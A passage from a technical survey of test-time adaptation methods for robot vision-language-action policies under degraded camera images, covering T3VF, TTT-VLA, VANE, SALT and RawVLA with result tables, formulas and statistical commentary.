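$\hat o_{t+n}$ is the image predicted at step $t$ for step $t+n$, $o_{t+n}$ is the image the camera recorded at step $t+n$, and $L_{\text{img}}$ is the image loss from the model's original training. Both $n$ and $B$ are 4. The update changes only the model's query tokens, a small set of learned input vectors that the model uses in predicting the image.

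A mismatch between the two images may come from a bad action rather than a bad prediction, for example when the model predicts a gripper closed around the bowl and the gripper then misses. Park and colleagues therefore sample five actions at every step and measure how much they vary. They use a pair only if this variance is among the lowest 30 percent of the last ten steps, on the reasoning that when the sampled actions agree, the error is more likely to be in the predicted image. In runs with a changed starting pose, the frozen model succeeded 29.0 percent of the time. Updating on every pair gave 29.8 percent, a fixed variance threshold 28.6, and the moving threshold 31.8. Episodes with the moving threshold took about 1.3 times as long as with the frozen model, compared with 1.7 times when the program used every pair.

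Park and colleagues applied T3VF to two versions of the Mantis model, one fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data with disturbances and one trained only on ordinary LIBERO.

| Altered factor | Trained with disturbances: frozen (%) | With T3VF (%) | Trained without: frozen (%) | With T3VF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pose | 29.0 | 31.8 | 15.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruction | 47.8 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sensor noise | 47.4 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 44.8 |
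| Object layout | 42.3 | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Background | 60.3 | 63.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| Camera viewpoint | 50.5 | 55.3 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Lighting | 67.8 | 72.4 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Average | 49.3 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 40.3 |

If Park and colleagues ran all 10,030 variants, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The first version's gain of 2.8 points is very unlikely to be chance, but the second's gain of 0.5 points could easily be. T3VF helped the second version less even though it had more to learn. Park and colleagues suggest that a model without any experience of the disturbances can learn less from the updates. For a single factor the standard error is closer to 2 points, so only the first version's gains for viewpoint and lighting stand out from chance variation. Results under sensor noise, the category closest to a faulty camera, hardly changed in either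 version.

### When the target image is corrupted

Park and colleagues do not discuss what happens when the observed image, which serves as the target, is itself degraded. A simple calculation suggests that it depends on the type of damage. Let $x$ be the clean future image and $c$ the change the camera adds, and suppose the image loss is a squared error. The update then reduces $\|\hat o - (x+c)\|^2$. If $c$ is random noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with the scene, the expected loss is

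$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat o - (x+c)\|^2 = \|\hat o - x\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2$$

The last term does not depend on the model, so the noise makes each update less precise but does not bias it. Blur and fog do bias the update, because they alter every frame in much the same way. The prediction with the lowest loss is then $x+c$, a blurred or foggy picture, so the update teaches the model to predict what the degraded camera will show. This may hurt the policy, because the loss does not reward a better grasp and a model trained on clear images learned to act on clear predictions.

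The sensor-noise category in LIBERO-Plus consists of blur and fog, which would fit the poor result there. With a new viewpoint or new lighting, however, the later image correctly shows the changed scene, so it is a sound target. The table is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

When a corruption such as fog starts partway through a task, the last few predictions from clear images get corrupted images as their targets. The filter does not prevent this because it measures the variance of the actions at the time of the prediction, when the view was still clear. Checking the quality of the target image too might help, but T3VF does not do this.

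### TTT-VLA: a latent prompt and a proxy task

A dirty lens does not affect the joint sensors, which tell the robot where its gripper is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTT-VLA*, use this position as the target (June 2026). They add a latent prompt to π0.5, a short block of learned vectors that the model receives along with the image and the instruction. They also add a second output module, which has to predict the gripper's position and opening from the image, the instruction and the latent prompt. This is the proxy task, a substitute for the real one that needs no labels. During training, the model learns both tasks together:

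$$L_{\text{train}} = L_{\text{action}} + L_{\text{state}}$$

In deployment the program can compute only $L_{\text{state}}$. It uses this loss to update the latent prompt $z$ and leaves every other weight alone:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z L_{\text{state}}$$

The part of the model that produces actions also receives the prompt $z$, so changing $z$ changes the robot's movements. As with PAD, the hope is that changes that improve the proxy task also improve the main one. When training on one type of robot, Zhang and colleagues cut the connection between prompt and actions throughout the first stage and half the time in the second, so that the prompt would carry information from the proxy task. Without these cuts, adding a prompt could make the basic policy worse.

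For each test, the policy first made 800 to 2,000 attempts in the new environment. The program stored the images and gripper positions from both successful and failed attempts, ran 500 or 1,000 update steps in batches of 128, and then held the prompt fixed. All the tests took place in SIMPLER, with models trained on real images. The "varied scenes" test averages results over altered versions of each scene.

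| Test | π0.5 (%) | With prompt and proxy task in training (%) | After the update in deployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 51.1 | 63.5 | 67.4 |
| Google robot, scenes matched to real ones | 67.5 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Google robot, varied scenes | 58.1 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| WidowX arm, trained on nine robots | 22.8 | 28.5 | 31.6 |

On the WidowX arm, 12.4 points of the 16.3-point gain came from the changed training and 3.9 from the update during deployment. That update turned 145 of 800 runs from failure to success and 114 from success to failure. The 3.9-point gain has a standard error of about 2 points, so its statistical significance is borderline. Many of the changes in outcome are probably random, since π0.5 samples its actions.

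Zhang and colleagues also repeated some runs with identical random numbers to find where the updated policy departs from the old one. In one run, the two policies moved almost identically until the gripper held the carrot. The old policy then kept pushing down against the table, while the updated one lifted the carrot. They found that most improvements similarly came from correcting one decision at a turning point in the task.

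The update takes 15 to 30 minutes on eight H100 processors. Collecting the 800 attempts on a real robot would take much longer, more than 13 hours at a minute each. Afterwards the new prompt adds no delay. The procedure could suit a lasting change, such as a scratched lens, but not one that appears mid-task. When Zhang and colleagues updated the prompt after every new sample instead, success fell sharply. They did not test the method on a real robot.

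The tests did not measure the effect of blur or other image damage separately either. Blur would leave the proxy task's target correct, which is an advantage over T3VF. But the proxy task only requires the model to locate the gripper, and a prompt that helps it find a large, familiar arm in a blurred image may not help it find a small bowl.

### A second test of latent prompts

*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, August 2026) applied the same kind of update to another policy, QwenPi, and found no benefit. Success fell from 64.3 to 63.9 percent on the WidowX tasks and from 73.6 to 70.7 percent on the Google robot. One cause may be that different tasks need different corrections. In another test, one prompt updated on all four WidowX tasks lowered success from 64.1 to 63.3 percent, while a separate prompt for each task raised it to 66.1 percent.

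VANE therefore keeps a bank of eight prompts and mixes two of them according to the image and instruction. It also changes the proxy task to predicting features of the image eight steps later. It updates a copy of the prompts while the robot continues with the old ones. It then compares both sets on the next four pairs of present and future images, and adopts the new prompts only if they predict better.

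In the trial, 19.4 percent of the proposed updates passed. A version with a single prompt had a success rate of 67.5 percent without updates, 67.3 percent when the program adopted every proposal, and 69.0 percent when it adopted only those that passed the trial. Updates raised the complete method's success rate by 0.5 points on WidowX, from 70.7 to 71.2 percent, and by 0.3 points on the Google robot.

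The trial seems a sensible precaution for any method that changes a policy during a task. But when camera images are degraded, it has the same weakness as T3VF, because an update that makes the model better at predicting foggy images could pass the trial in fog.

### Reinforcement learning during deployment

EVOLVE-VLA has no simulator to report success, so it takes its reward from a learned estimate of task progress. In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that EVOLVE-VLA relies on GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of a group of attempts. They consider the computation too heavy for real-time control.

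TT-VLA (unrelated to TTT-VLA) learns within a single attempt. A pretrained model, VLAC, estimates the progress $p_t$, between 0 and 1, from the instruction and the images so far. The reward for an action is the resulting change in progress, $r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$. TT-VLA ignores later rewards. This allows quick updates but penalises a useful step back, such as opening the gripper to correct a bad grasp.

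Liu and colleagues tested image noise. With weaker noise, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 40.8 to 42.9 percent, and with stronger noise from 30.0 to 31.3 percent. For Nora, another VLA, the rates rose from 36.7 to 41.7 percent and from 22.9 to 27.1 percent. Most of the published percentages fit 240 runs per condition, which would give each difference a standard error of 4 points or more. No single gain is convincing, though all four differences are positive. VLAC also estimates progress from the noisy images, so its errors may limit what the policy can learn.

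*Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no progress estimate. In 2,000 LIBERO runs of a token-based version of OpenVLA-OFT, runs in which the model gave its own actions higher probability succeeded more often. The method collects a batch of exploratory runs, picks the most confident one for each task, and rewards the others for resembling it or the best earlier ones. This raised the average success rate of the paper's token-based models to 97.2 percent without any external reward. On a degraded image, though, the most confident run may be wrong, and the policy would then learn to copy it.

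### Learning from new demonstrations

If a person can record demonstrations under the new conditions, the policy can again learn from correct actions, and small updates can achieve far more. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, used one demonstration per task from the new camera position. Their FTM method, which rescales and shifts π0.5's image features with about 4,000 trained parameters, raised success under new viewpoints from 48.5 to 87.1 percent. FLA, which adjusts the image encoder itself with 4.7 million, raised it to 90.8 percent. Under image noise, success was already 93.5 percent, and FLA raised it to 94.6 percent. Kim, Kim and Gong (2026), in *VLA-ZO*, used only five demonstrations for 40 tasks and avoided the backward pass of ordinary training, which needs a lot of memory. VLA-ZO instead tries small random changes to the weights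 and keeps the directions that reduce the error. This raised π0.5's success under new viewpoints from 48.3 to 58.2 percent in 25 minutes, or to 63.6 percent in 78 minutes. With a moved and blurred outside camera, the 78-minute version raised success from 49.2 to 55.8 percent. Both methods are quick forms of retraining, and somebody has to notice the change and demonstrate the task again. Lee and colleagues point out that a robot whose view changes during a task has no such demonstrations, so their method learns from the robot's own earlier plan.

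## Learning from the unexecuted part of the previous plan (2026)

A robot often executes only the first few actions of a planned chunk before it takes new pictures and computes a new chunk. It discards the remaining actions, which were planned for the next moments. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed using these leftover actions as a training target when the camera image degrades during a task. Their method, SALT (Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories), adjusts a few thousand of the policy's parameters at each replan so that the plan computed from the degraded image agrees better with the previous plan.

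### Two plans for the same moment

Suppose each chunk contains six actions and the robot executes three before replanning. The first chunk, computed from a clear image, covers steps 1 to 6. The robot executes steps 1 to 3, and then the image blurs. The next chunk, computed from the blurred image, covers steps 4 to 9, so the policy has planned steps 4 to 6 twice, once from each image. The table gives invented values for the sideways movement at each step, in millimetres.

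| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the clear image | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | – | – | – |
| From the blurred image, before the update | – | – | – | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| From the blurred image, after the update | – | – | – | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The clear plan would have moved the gripper another 12 millimetres in steps 4 to 6. The blurred plan moves it 26 millimetres, which is 14 too far. SALT briefly trains the policy on the clear values (6, 4 and 2) and recomputes the chunk from the same blurred image, which reduces the excess to 9 millimetres. The robot executes moves of 8, 7 and 6 millimetres, and the chunk's remaining values (4, 3 and 1) become the target at the next replan.

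One update can realistically bring the policy's plan about a third closer to the one it would have made from a clean image of the same scene. Under Gaussian blur, Lee and colleagues found that one update reduced the median distance between the two plans by 34 percent for SmolVLA and 37 percent for GR00T N1.7.

### The update

Both policies use flow matching, and SALT trains them with the same kind of loss as their original training. The leftover $Y$ takes the place of a human demonstration:

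$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,\tau}\left[\frac{1}{7n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\| v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)_j - (Y_j-\epsilon_j)\right\|^2\right], \qquad A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau\, Y$$

Here $n$ is the number of leftover actions, each made up of seven numbers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. As in the formula for π0, $\tau$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions), and $v$ is the network's output for the current, degraded image $o$. The loss is small when the network's output, given a partly noisy version of the leftover actions, points from the noise toward the leftover actions. The program averages the loss over eight random draws of $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ and ignores the end of the new chunk, which the old plan does not cover.

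SALT changes only a small part of the network. The layers that produce actions take in information from the image and the instruction through cross-attention, in which a matrix $W$ turns each feature into a key, and the keys determine how much attention each feature receives. The program splits every such matrix into fixed directions $U$ and $V$ and strengths $\sigma_i$ (a singular value decomposition), and learns one scale $\beta_i$ for each strength:

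$$W(\beta) = U\,\text{diag}\!\left(\sigma_i\, e^{\beta_i}\right)V^{\top}, \qquad |\beta_i| \le 0.15$$

When every $\beta_i$ is zero, this is the original matrix. The limit keeps each strength between 86 and 116 percent of its trained value, which restricts the damage a bad target can do. SmolVLA has 2,560 of these scales in the 0.45-billion-parameter version that Zhang and colleagues tested for LIBERO-MAX. GR00T N1.7, a model for humanoid robots that NVIDIA (2026) released in April, has 24,576.

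At each replan with updates switched on, SALT does the following:

1. The policy computes a provisional chunk from the new image.
2. The program takes the unexecuted part of the previous chunk as a fixed target and makes five gradient steps on the scales.
3. The updated policy computes the chunk again, and the robot executes the beginning of it.
4. The program keeps the updated scales, and the rest of the new chunk becomes the next target.

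At the start of every run, the program sets the scales back to zero.

Other methods also use the overlap between plans but don't change the policy's weights. BID selects a proposal that agrees with the old plan. In real-time chunking, Black and colleagues keep unchanged the actions that the robot will execute while the new chunk is computed, and steer the rest of that chunk towards the old one. In both methods, the old plan directly affects only the next chunk. SALT stores the correction in the policy's weights, so it can also improve plans for later images. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving a degraded image to policies whose last SALT update was one, two or three replans earlier. These policies' plans were closer to the clean-image plan than the frozen policy's plan was, and they were closest when the last update was most recent.

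### Results under blur and fog

The main test used LIBERO's Long suite, with four kinds of blur and fog. Each corruption affected both cameras, began at a random point 30 to 70 percent of the way through the task, and lasted until the end. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions and executes 8, which leaves 42 as a target. GR00T predicts 16 and executes 8. The table gives success rates over 200 runs per corruption.

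| Corruption | SmolVLA, frozen (%) | SmolVLA, SALT (%) | GR00T N1.7, frozen (%) | GR00T N1.7, SALT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 68.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Zoom blur | 29.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 63.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.5 | 58.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| Fog | 46.0 | 54.0 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Average | 43.9 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 66.0 |

Each average covers 1,000 runs, so both average gains are far larger than chance would explain. On clean images, SmolVLA succeeded in 71.5 percent of runs without SALT and 70.5 percent with it, a difference of two runs in 200. SALT therefore recovered about a third of the success that SmolVLA lost to corruption, with almost no loss on clean images. When only the outside camera was degraded, SALT raised success from 54.0 to 60.4 percent.

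In the other three LIBERO suites, corruption hurt the frozen policies less and SALT helped less. SALT raised SmolVLA's average success from 74.3 to 79.4 percent and GR00T's from 87.6 to 89.8 percent. But with SALT, SmolVLA did 1 to 3 points worse in fog in all three suites, and GR00T's success under Gaussian blur in the Spatial suite fell from 87.0 to 81.0 percent. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that SALT does little for a policy that already copes well with the corruption.

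### ActMAD and self-training as controls

Lee and colleagues also applied ActMAD to both VLAs. Mirza and colleagues had used this method to adapt car detectors to fog by pulling the network's internal activations back to their usual averages. For SmolVLA, the program recorded those averages from 1,888 clean frames of the same ten tasks, then took one gradient step on the vision encoder at every replan, using the eight most recent frames.

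None of the comparison methods, including ActMAD, averaged more than 46.0 percent with SmolVLA or 63.1 percent with GR00T. The similarity of successive frames may have limited ActMAD. ActMAD was also sensitive to its settings. The learning rate that worked for SmolVLA made GR00T fail in every clean run, so Lee and colleagues had to use one a hundred times smaller for that model.

Another control, self-training, makes the same update to the same scales, but its target is the chunk the policy just computed from the degraded image. It also stayed at or below those two averages. The update probably just reinforces a plan that the blur has already distorted, much as Tent can raise a classifier's confidence in a wrong class.

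### Why the target has to be the robot's own last plan

Self-training differs from SALT only in its target and when that target was planned. Further tests with SmolVLA varied the target in other ways and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers. Lee and colleagues report how many runs each target won or lost against the leftover, and the success rates below are calculated from those counts.

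| Target for the update | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None (frozen policy) | 43.9 |
| Leftover of the previous chunk (SALT) | 53.2 |
| Previous chunk in shuffled order | 41.1 |
| Plan for the same moment from another clean run of the task | 43.2 |
| Plan from a clean version of the current image | 56.9 |

A plan from another clean run of the same task does not help, because the objects and the gripper were in slightly different places in that run and its movements do not fit the current one. The timing also has to match. Shifting the leftover plan by only four actions, or a fifth of a second, eliminated the gain.

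A deployed robot could not compute the target in the last row, because doing so requires a clean version of the degraded image. The row indicates how much a better target could help. Even this target recovers slightly less than half of the lost success, so much of the remaining loss must come from the update itself, for example because 2,560 scales and five steps cannot fully correct for the blur.

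The number of leftover actions matters less. Training on only the first 16 of SmolVLA's 42 leftover actions worked about as well as training on all of them, but training on fewer than 16 was less effective.

Most of the gain came from updates that built on one another. SmolVLA succeeded in 53.2 percent of runs when each update started from the weights left by the previous one. It succeeded in 45.5 percent with a single update when the gate first switched on, and in 45.0 percent when the program updated at every replan but started from the original weights each time.

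### On a real robot

The real-world tests used SmolVLA on an arm with an overhead camera and a wrist camera. The three tasks were to put two toy cats into two cups, to put a block in a drawer and close it, and to stack one block on another and put a third in a cup. About 30 percent of the way through each run, Lee and colleagues added blur or fog to both camera streams with software, switched off the room lights, or held a mesh in front of the overhead camera. The robot paused for three seconds for the two physical changes. Each method had 20 runs for each combination of task and disturbance.

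The main measure was a progress score with partial credit, so placing one cat correctly and then failing scores 0.5. SALT raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.61, with similar gains for the software changes (0.46 to 0.61) and the physical ones (0.51 to 0.62). The physical result is useful evidence because a dark room changes a camera image in more ways than a simulated filter does.

Complete successes remained rare.

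| Method | Cats in cups (of 80) | Drawer (of 80) | Stacking (of 80) | All tasks (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 4 | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| ActMAD | 6 | 16 | 1 | 23 |
| Self-training | 4 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| SALT | 15 | 31 | 1 | 47 |

SALT raised the success rate from 9 to 20 percent of runs, a difference with a standard error of about 3 points. BID had 32 successes. Without any disturbance, the frozen policy completed 30 of 60 runs, so SALT recovered about a quarter of the success rate lost to the disturbance. Failing four times out of five is too often for deployment, but the policy was unreliable even in clean runs, especially in the stacking task, where it succeeded in only 4 of 20.

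The results for single conditions are very uncertain. With the lights off, SALT completed the drawer task 14 times out of 20, more often than the frozen policy with the lights on (10 out of 20). Under Gaussian blur, no method completed the drawer task.

### When the image is bad from the start

SALT depends on a plan that the policy made before the image degraded. If the lens is already dirty when the task begins, even the first plan comes from a degraded image, and training on its unexecuted part mainly makes the policy consistent with its own error. The table shows how SmolVLA's success depends on when the corruption begins, with 1,000 runs in each row.

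| Start of the corruption | Frozen (%) | SALT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 32.5 | 32.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 percent of the way through | 33.5 | 50.0 | 16.5 |
| 25 percent | 40.0 | 54.1 | 14.1 |
| 50 percent | 45.1 | 57.0 | 11.9 |
| 75 percent | 53.9 | 62.5 | 8.6 |

The frozen policy does badly in both of the top two rows, and a clean start improves its result by only about a point. With SALT, the same clean start adds 17 points. Among the later rows, the gain from SALT is larger when the corruption begins earlier, because SALT then has more replans in which to make corrections.

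One result does not fit this explanation neatly. In a version of the main test, Lee and colleagues skipped only the update at the moment the corruption began, which trains the policy on the clean plan. The policy still succeeded 48.9 percent of the time, 5 points above the frozen policy. All the later targets came from degraded images, as they do when the image is bad from the start, yet here they helped. Perhaps the first blurred plan is better when the arm is already on the right path, since the joint readings are still correct and the policy needs less information from the image, but the experiments do not settle this.

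In the gradual schedule, the corruption grew from nothing to full strength over eight replans, so the early leftovers came from nearly clean images. SALT raised success from 37.6 to 46.0 percent. In the temporary schedule, the corruption cleared after eight replans, or about three seconds of motion. SALT raised success from 57.2 to 64.9 percent, although it kept updating after the image was clean again. In both tests and in the runs with a bad first image, SALT ran without a gate and updated at every replan.

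Frozen policies generally handle a degraded image better when the degradation starts after the robot has begun moving. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten policies on chains of five instructions, comparing changes present at the start of an instruction with the same changes introduced while the robot was moving. Changes to what the robot sees, such as sensor noise or a shifted camera, reduced performance by 5.4 fewer points when they came mid-motion. Returning the arm to its position at the start of the instruction removed the advantage, so it apparently came from the progress already made.

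Pakdamansavoji also tested the policies on the next instruction with the change still in place. Policies that had completed the first instruction were 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one than they were without the change. This is a problem for SALT, which discards its corrections at the end of every run. If the lens stays dirty, SALT starts the next task with the original weights and a bad first image, the one condition in which it does not help.

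### The feature-change gate

The program has to decide when to start updating without being told that anything is wrong. Unlike the gate in LIBERO-MAX, which examines one image at a time, SALT's gate compares successive images. The policy's vision encoder turns each image into a set of features, one vector $F_i$ for each part of the image. At replan $r$, the gate measures how much the direction of each vector has changed:

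$$d_{r,i} = 1 - \frac{F_{r-1,i}\cdot F_{r,i}}{\|F_{r-1,i}\|\,\|F_{r,i}\|}$$

Some change is normal because the arm moves. The gate therefore takes the median $m_i$ and the typical spread $s_i$ of each vector's changes in 20 clean runs, and computes how many spreads the new change lies above the median, $z_{r,i} = (d_{r,i}-m_i)/s_i$. The score is an average over all $N$ vectors:

$$S_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min\big(10,\ \max(0,\ z_{r,i})\big)$$

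Negative values of $z_{r,i}$ count as 0, and values above 10 count as 10. Suppose a patch of tabletop normally changes by 0.02 between replans, with a spread of 0.01. If fog changes it by 0.08, that patch contributes 6. If the gripper passes over the patch and changes it by 0.5, it contributes 10 instead of 48, so a few patches cannot trigger the gate on their own. When $S_r$ exceeds a threshold, updates begin and continue until the end of the run.

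The threshold is 0.9 times the highest score in the clean calibration runs, so some false alarms are expected. The gate switched on in 26.5 percent of SmolVLA's clean runs and 12.5 percent of GR00T's. The clean success rates show that these false alarms did little harm, presumably because successive plans from clean images mostly agree, so there is little to correct.

For SmolVLA, the gate missed only one of 1,000 corrupted runs, though in 9 percent it had already switched on before the corruption began. For GR00T, it missed 246. It detected more than 90 percent of Gaussian, zoom and glass blur corruptions, but only 31.5 percent of motion blur and about 31 percent of fog. The frozen GR00T did best under motion blur and fog, with success rates of 76.5 and 78.0 percent. A corruption that barely changes the features may also barely change the actions, in which case missing it does little harm.

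If the gate switches on one replan late, the unexecuted part of the previous plan already comes from a degraded image, and the clean plan is lost. Of the alarms after the onset, 98.9 percent came at the right replan for SmolVLA and 91.7 percent for GR00T. The gate can miss a slow change because the features don't jump at any single moment. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding up evidence over several replans. Where a policy keeps the cameras separate, the gate takes its features from the outside camera, so a smear on the wrist camera alone would probably not trigger it.

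Disagreement between successive plans could provide another signal. STAC, a method from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), measures how far successive plans differ over the same future steps and raises a warning when the difference exceeds a level calibrated on successful runs. Lee and colleagues measured a similar gap, whose median rose at the onset of corruption from 0.172 to 0.442 for SmolVLA and from 0.309 to 0.485 for GR00T. A gate based on this gap would respond to the effect on the actions instead of the change in the image, but GR00T's two medians are not far apart.

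SALT is effective without a gate. With updates at every replan, SmolVLA's success averaged 54.5 percent under corruption and was 69.5 percent in clean runs, compared with 53.2 and 70.5 percent with the gate. Both differences could be due to chance. The gate does save computing time. Without it, a SmolVLA replan takes on average 4.2 times as long as the frozen policy's, in both clean and corrupted runs. With it, the average is 1.5 times as long in clean runs and 2.9 times in corrupted ones. For GR00T, the figures are 5.0 without the gate, and 1.4 and 3.4 with it.

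### What the wait means for a moving robot

The averages for corrupted runs include the replans before the corruption began. Once updates are on, every SmolVLA replan takes 559 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 135 for the frozen policy. The five gradient steps take 269 milliseconds, and computing the chunk again takes 143. Most of the remaining time goes to computing the provisional chunk. For GR00T, an update raises the replan time from 140 milliseconds to 724. A smaller computer on the robot would probably need longer.

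The robot waits for the new chunk before it moves again. A control step in LIBERO lasts 50 milliseconds (Chen, 2026, *Same Path, Less Time*), so the eight actions that each policy executes per replan take 400 milliseconds. The table shows how much of its time a robot at this speed would spend standing still.

| Policy | Motion per replan (ms) | Wait, frozen (ms) | Wait, with update (ms) | Time standing still, frozen (%) | Time standing still, with updates (%) |
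|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 400 | 135 | 559 | 25 | 58 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 400 | 140 | 724 | 26 | 64 |

The real arm executed 25 actions per replan at 30 hertz, or 833 milliseconds of motion. With the same computing time, it would stand still 40 percent of the time.

Even in a static scene, the wait may lower the success rate as well as slow the robot. Chen kept the simulation running while the policy computed. Across 200 runs in two LIBERO suites, SmolVLA succeeded 75.0 percent of the time with no delay and 64.0 percent when it had to stop for five control steps at every replan. π0.5, which stopped for three steps, fell only from 96.3 to 95.8 percent. A SmolVLA replan with a SALT update would take twelve steps. If the simulator paused during computation in SALT's tests, as it usually does, the 53.2 percent does not include any loss from the longer wait.

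The robot could instead keep following the old plan while the computer works on the update. SmolVLA's 42 leftover actions would last 2.1 seconds, long enough to cover the update, but GR00T's eight would run out after 400 of the 724 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues tested only the version in which the robot waits. Moving during the update also has a drawback, since the new chunk would be based on an image more than half a second old. In *Reflex*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) tested SmolVLA with a conveyor belt and a rolling ball, and found that planning in the background worked better than waiting only if the policy replanned often enough.

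Moving objects leave much less time. *FoveaWAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a block that slides down a ramp at 0.9 metres per second and travels 18 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. It would travel half a metre during a SmolVLA replan with an update. In the paper's tests with moving objects, an extra delay of 150 milliseconds lowered π0.5's success rate from 54.4 to 28.1 percent, and SALT adds 424 milliseconds to a SmolVLA replan. Even a target moving at 6 centimetres per second, the speed in one of Chen's tests, would travel more than 3 centimetres before the robot started to move again.

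Fewer gradient steps or a lighter update could shorten the wait, but Lee and colleagues leave both to future work. A faster update would not fix their method's problem with moving objects. If somebody moves the bowl or changes the goal, the unexecuted actions still lead to the old location, and training on them makes the policy slower to follow the change. A false alarm could then do harm, and a moved object might itself change the image enough to trigger the gate.

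## Using raw sensor data and scene geometry to rebuild the view (2026)

Two front-ends from autumn 2026 use information that SALT and CRT lack. RawVLA (September) works on the camera sensor's raw measurements, and Homeward (November) uses the geometry of the scene and the robot to redraw the image from a moved camera. SALT instead needs a plan from before the image degraded, and CRT estimates missing detail from the scenes in its training data. When a camera stream goes black or freezes, RawVLA and Homeward have no current image to work on.

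### What a camera discards

A camera sensor measures how much light reaches each pixel through a red, green or blue filter. An image signal processor (ISP), usually built into the camera, turns these raw values into an ordinary RGB image. It fills in the missing colours at each pixel, sets the brightness, corrects for the tint of the lighting, applies a tone curve that controls contrast, and rounds the result, typically to 256 levels per colour.

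Exposure is measured in stops, and each stop doubles or halves the signal. Changing it by $e$ stops turns a raw value $R$ between 0 and 1 into

$$R_e = \min(1,\ 2^e R)$$

If a bowl has the value 0.3 and the plate behind it 0.4, two extra stops multiply these by four, to 1.2 and 1.6, and both are cut off at 1. Dividing by four afterwards gives 0.25 for both, so the edge between bowl and plate is lost. In the dark, rounding can similarly turn two different faint values into 0. A front-end that receives the raw values can choose the brightness before these losses occur, but it cannot recover highlights that saturated the sensor itself.

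In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the exposure of simulated LIBERO images, then compared correcting the brightness in the finished RGB image with correcting it in 10-bit raw data. The table shows the success rates of two frozen policies.

| Exposure (stops) | π0.5, RGB corrected (%) | π0.5, raw corrected (%) | π0, RGB corrected (%) | π0, raw corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
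| −8 | 0.1 | 83.7 | 2.0 | 72.2 |
| −7 | 16.9 | 95.8 | 25.7 | 87.2 |
| −6 | 83.4 | 96.7 | 75.4 | 90.6 |
| −4 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| +2 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| +3 | 39.7 | 92.1 | 60.9 | 81.2 |
| +4 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 34.6 |

For moderate exposure changes, correcting the RGB image works about as well as correcting the raw data. Raw data helps with extreme changes until +4 stops, where too many raw values are clipped as well. With two world-action models, raw correction did worse on average than RGB correction.

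The results for a fifth policy, Qwen3-OFT, suggest a fault in the test set-up. Its success rate fell from 98 to about 16 percent after almost any small change in exposure or colour, yet it was 97 percent when the raw correction followed an exposure change of −6 stops.

The exposure test also left out sensor noise, which brightening amplifies along with the signal. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues darkened the raw signal, added realistic noise and then restored the brightness. π0.5 succeeded in 96.8 percent of runs at −3 stops, 83.2 percent at −4, 9.7 percent at −5 and 0.1 percent at −6. The table's raw results for very dark images are therefore a best case, and a practical front end also has to remove noise.

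### How RawVLA works

RawVLA replaces the camera's fixed ISP with one that adjusts to the scene:

1. It merges the current raw frame with the previous five to reduce noise. The program compares small patches at each spatial frequency and gives little weight to differences that suggest motion, since a plain average would blur the moving arm.
2. A network with about 887,000 parameters summarises the brightness and colours of the frame, and combines them with a running summary of earlier frames.
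3. The network outputs 16 numbers that set the exposure, white balance, colour mixing and tone curve.
4. The program applies these settings to every pixel:

$$Y = T\!\left(2^{e} A\, W X\right)$$

Here $X$ is the merged raw frame, $W$ the white balance, $A$ the colour-mixing matrix, $e$ the exposure and $T$ the tone curve, with values clipped to between 0 and 1. Because RawVLA applies the same settings to the whole image, it can't add a pot that isn't there, as CRT might, and it can't fill in a hidden region.

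Training RawVLA leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires access to them, because the program has to calculate how a change in the image would affect the actions. The main loss is the policy's imitation loss on recorded demonstrations. Two small additional losses keep the average brightness and the colours in a normal range. Liu and colleagues tested these losses with π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Across five light levels, success averaged 57.1 percent with all three losses, 47.9 percent without the imitation loss and 33.7 percent with the imitation loss alone. The fixed ISP averaged 46.8 percent. Each policy needs its own RawVLA, which takes 2,000 training updates on one graphics processor.

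### RawVLA in bad light

For the main tests, Liu and colleagues changed the lamps inside the simulator and added sensor noise. The table gives π0.5's success rates.

| Light | LIBERO, fixed ISP (%) | LIBERO, RawVLA (%) | RoboTwin, fixed ISP (%) | RoboTwin, RawVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low | 3.6 | 38.7 | 17.3 | 26.0 |
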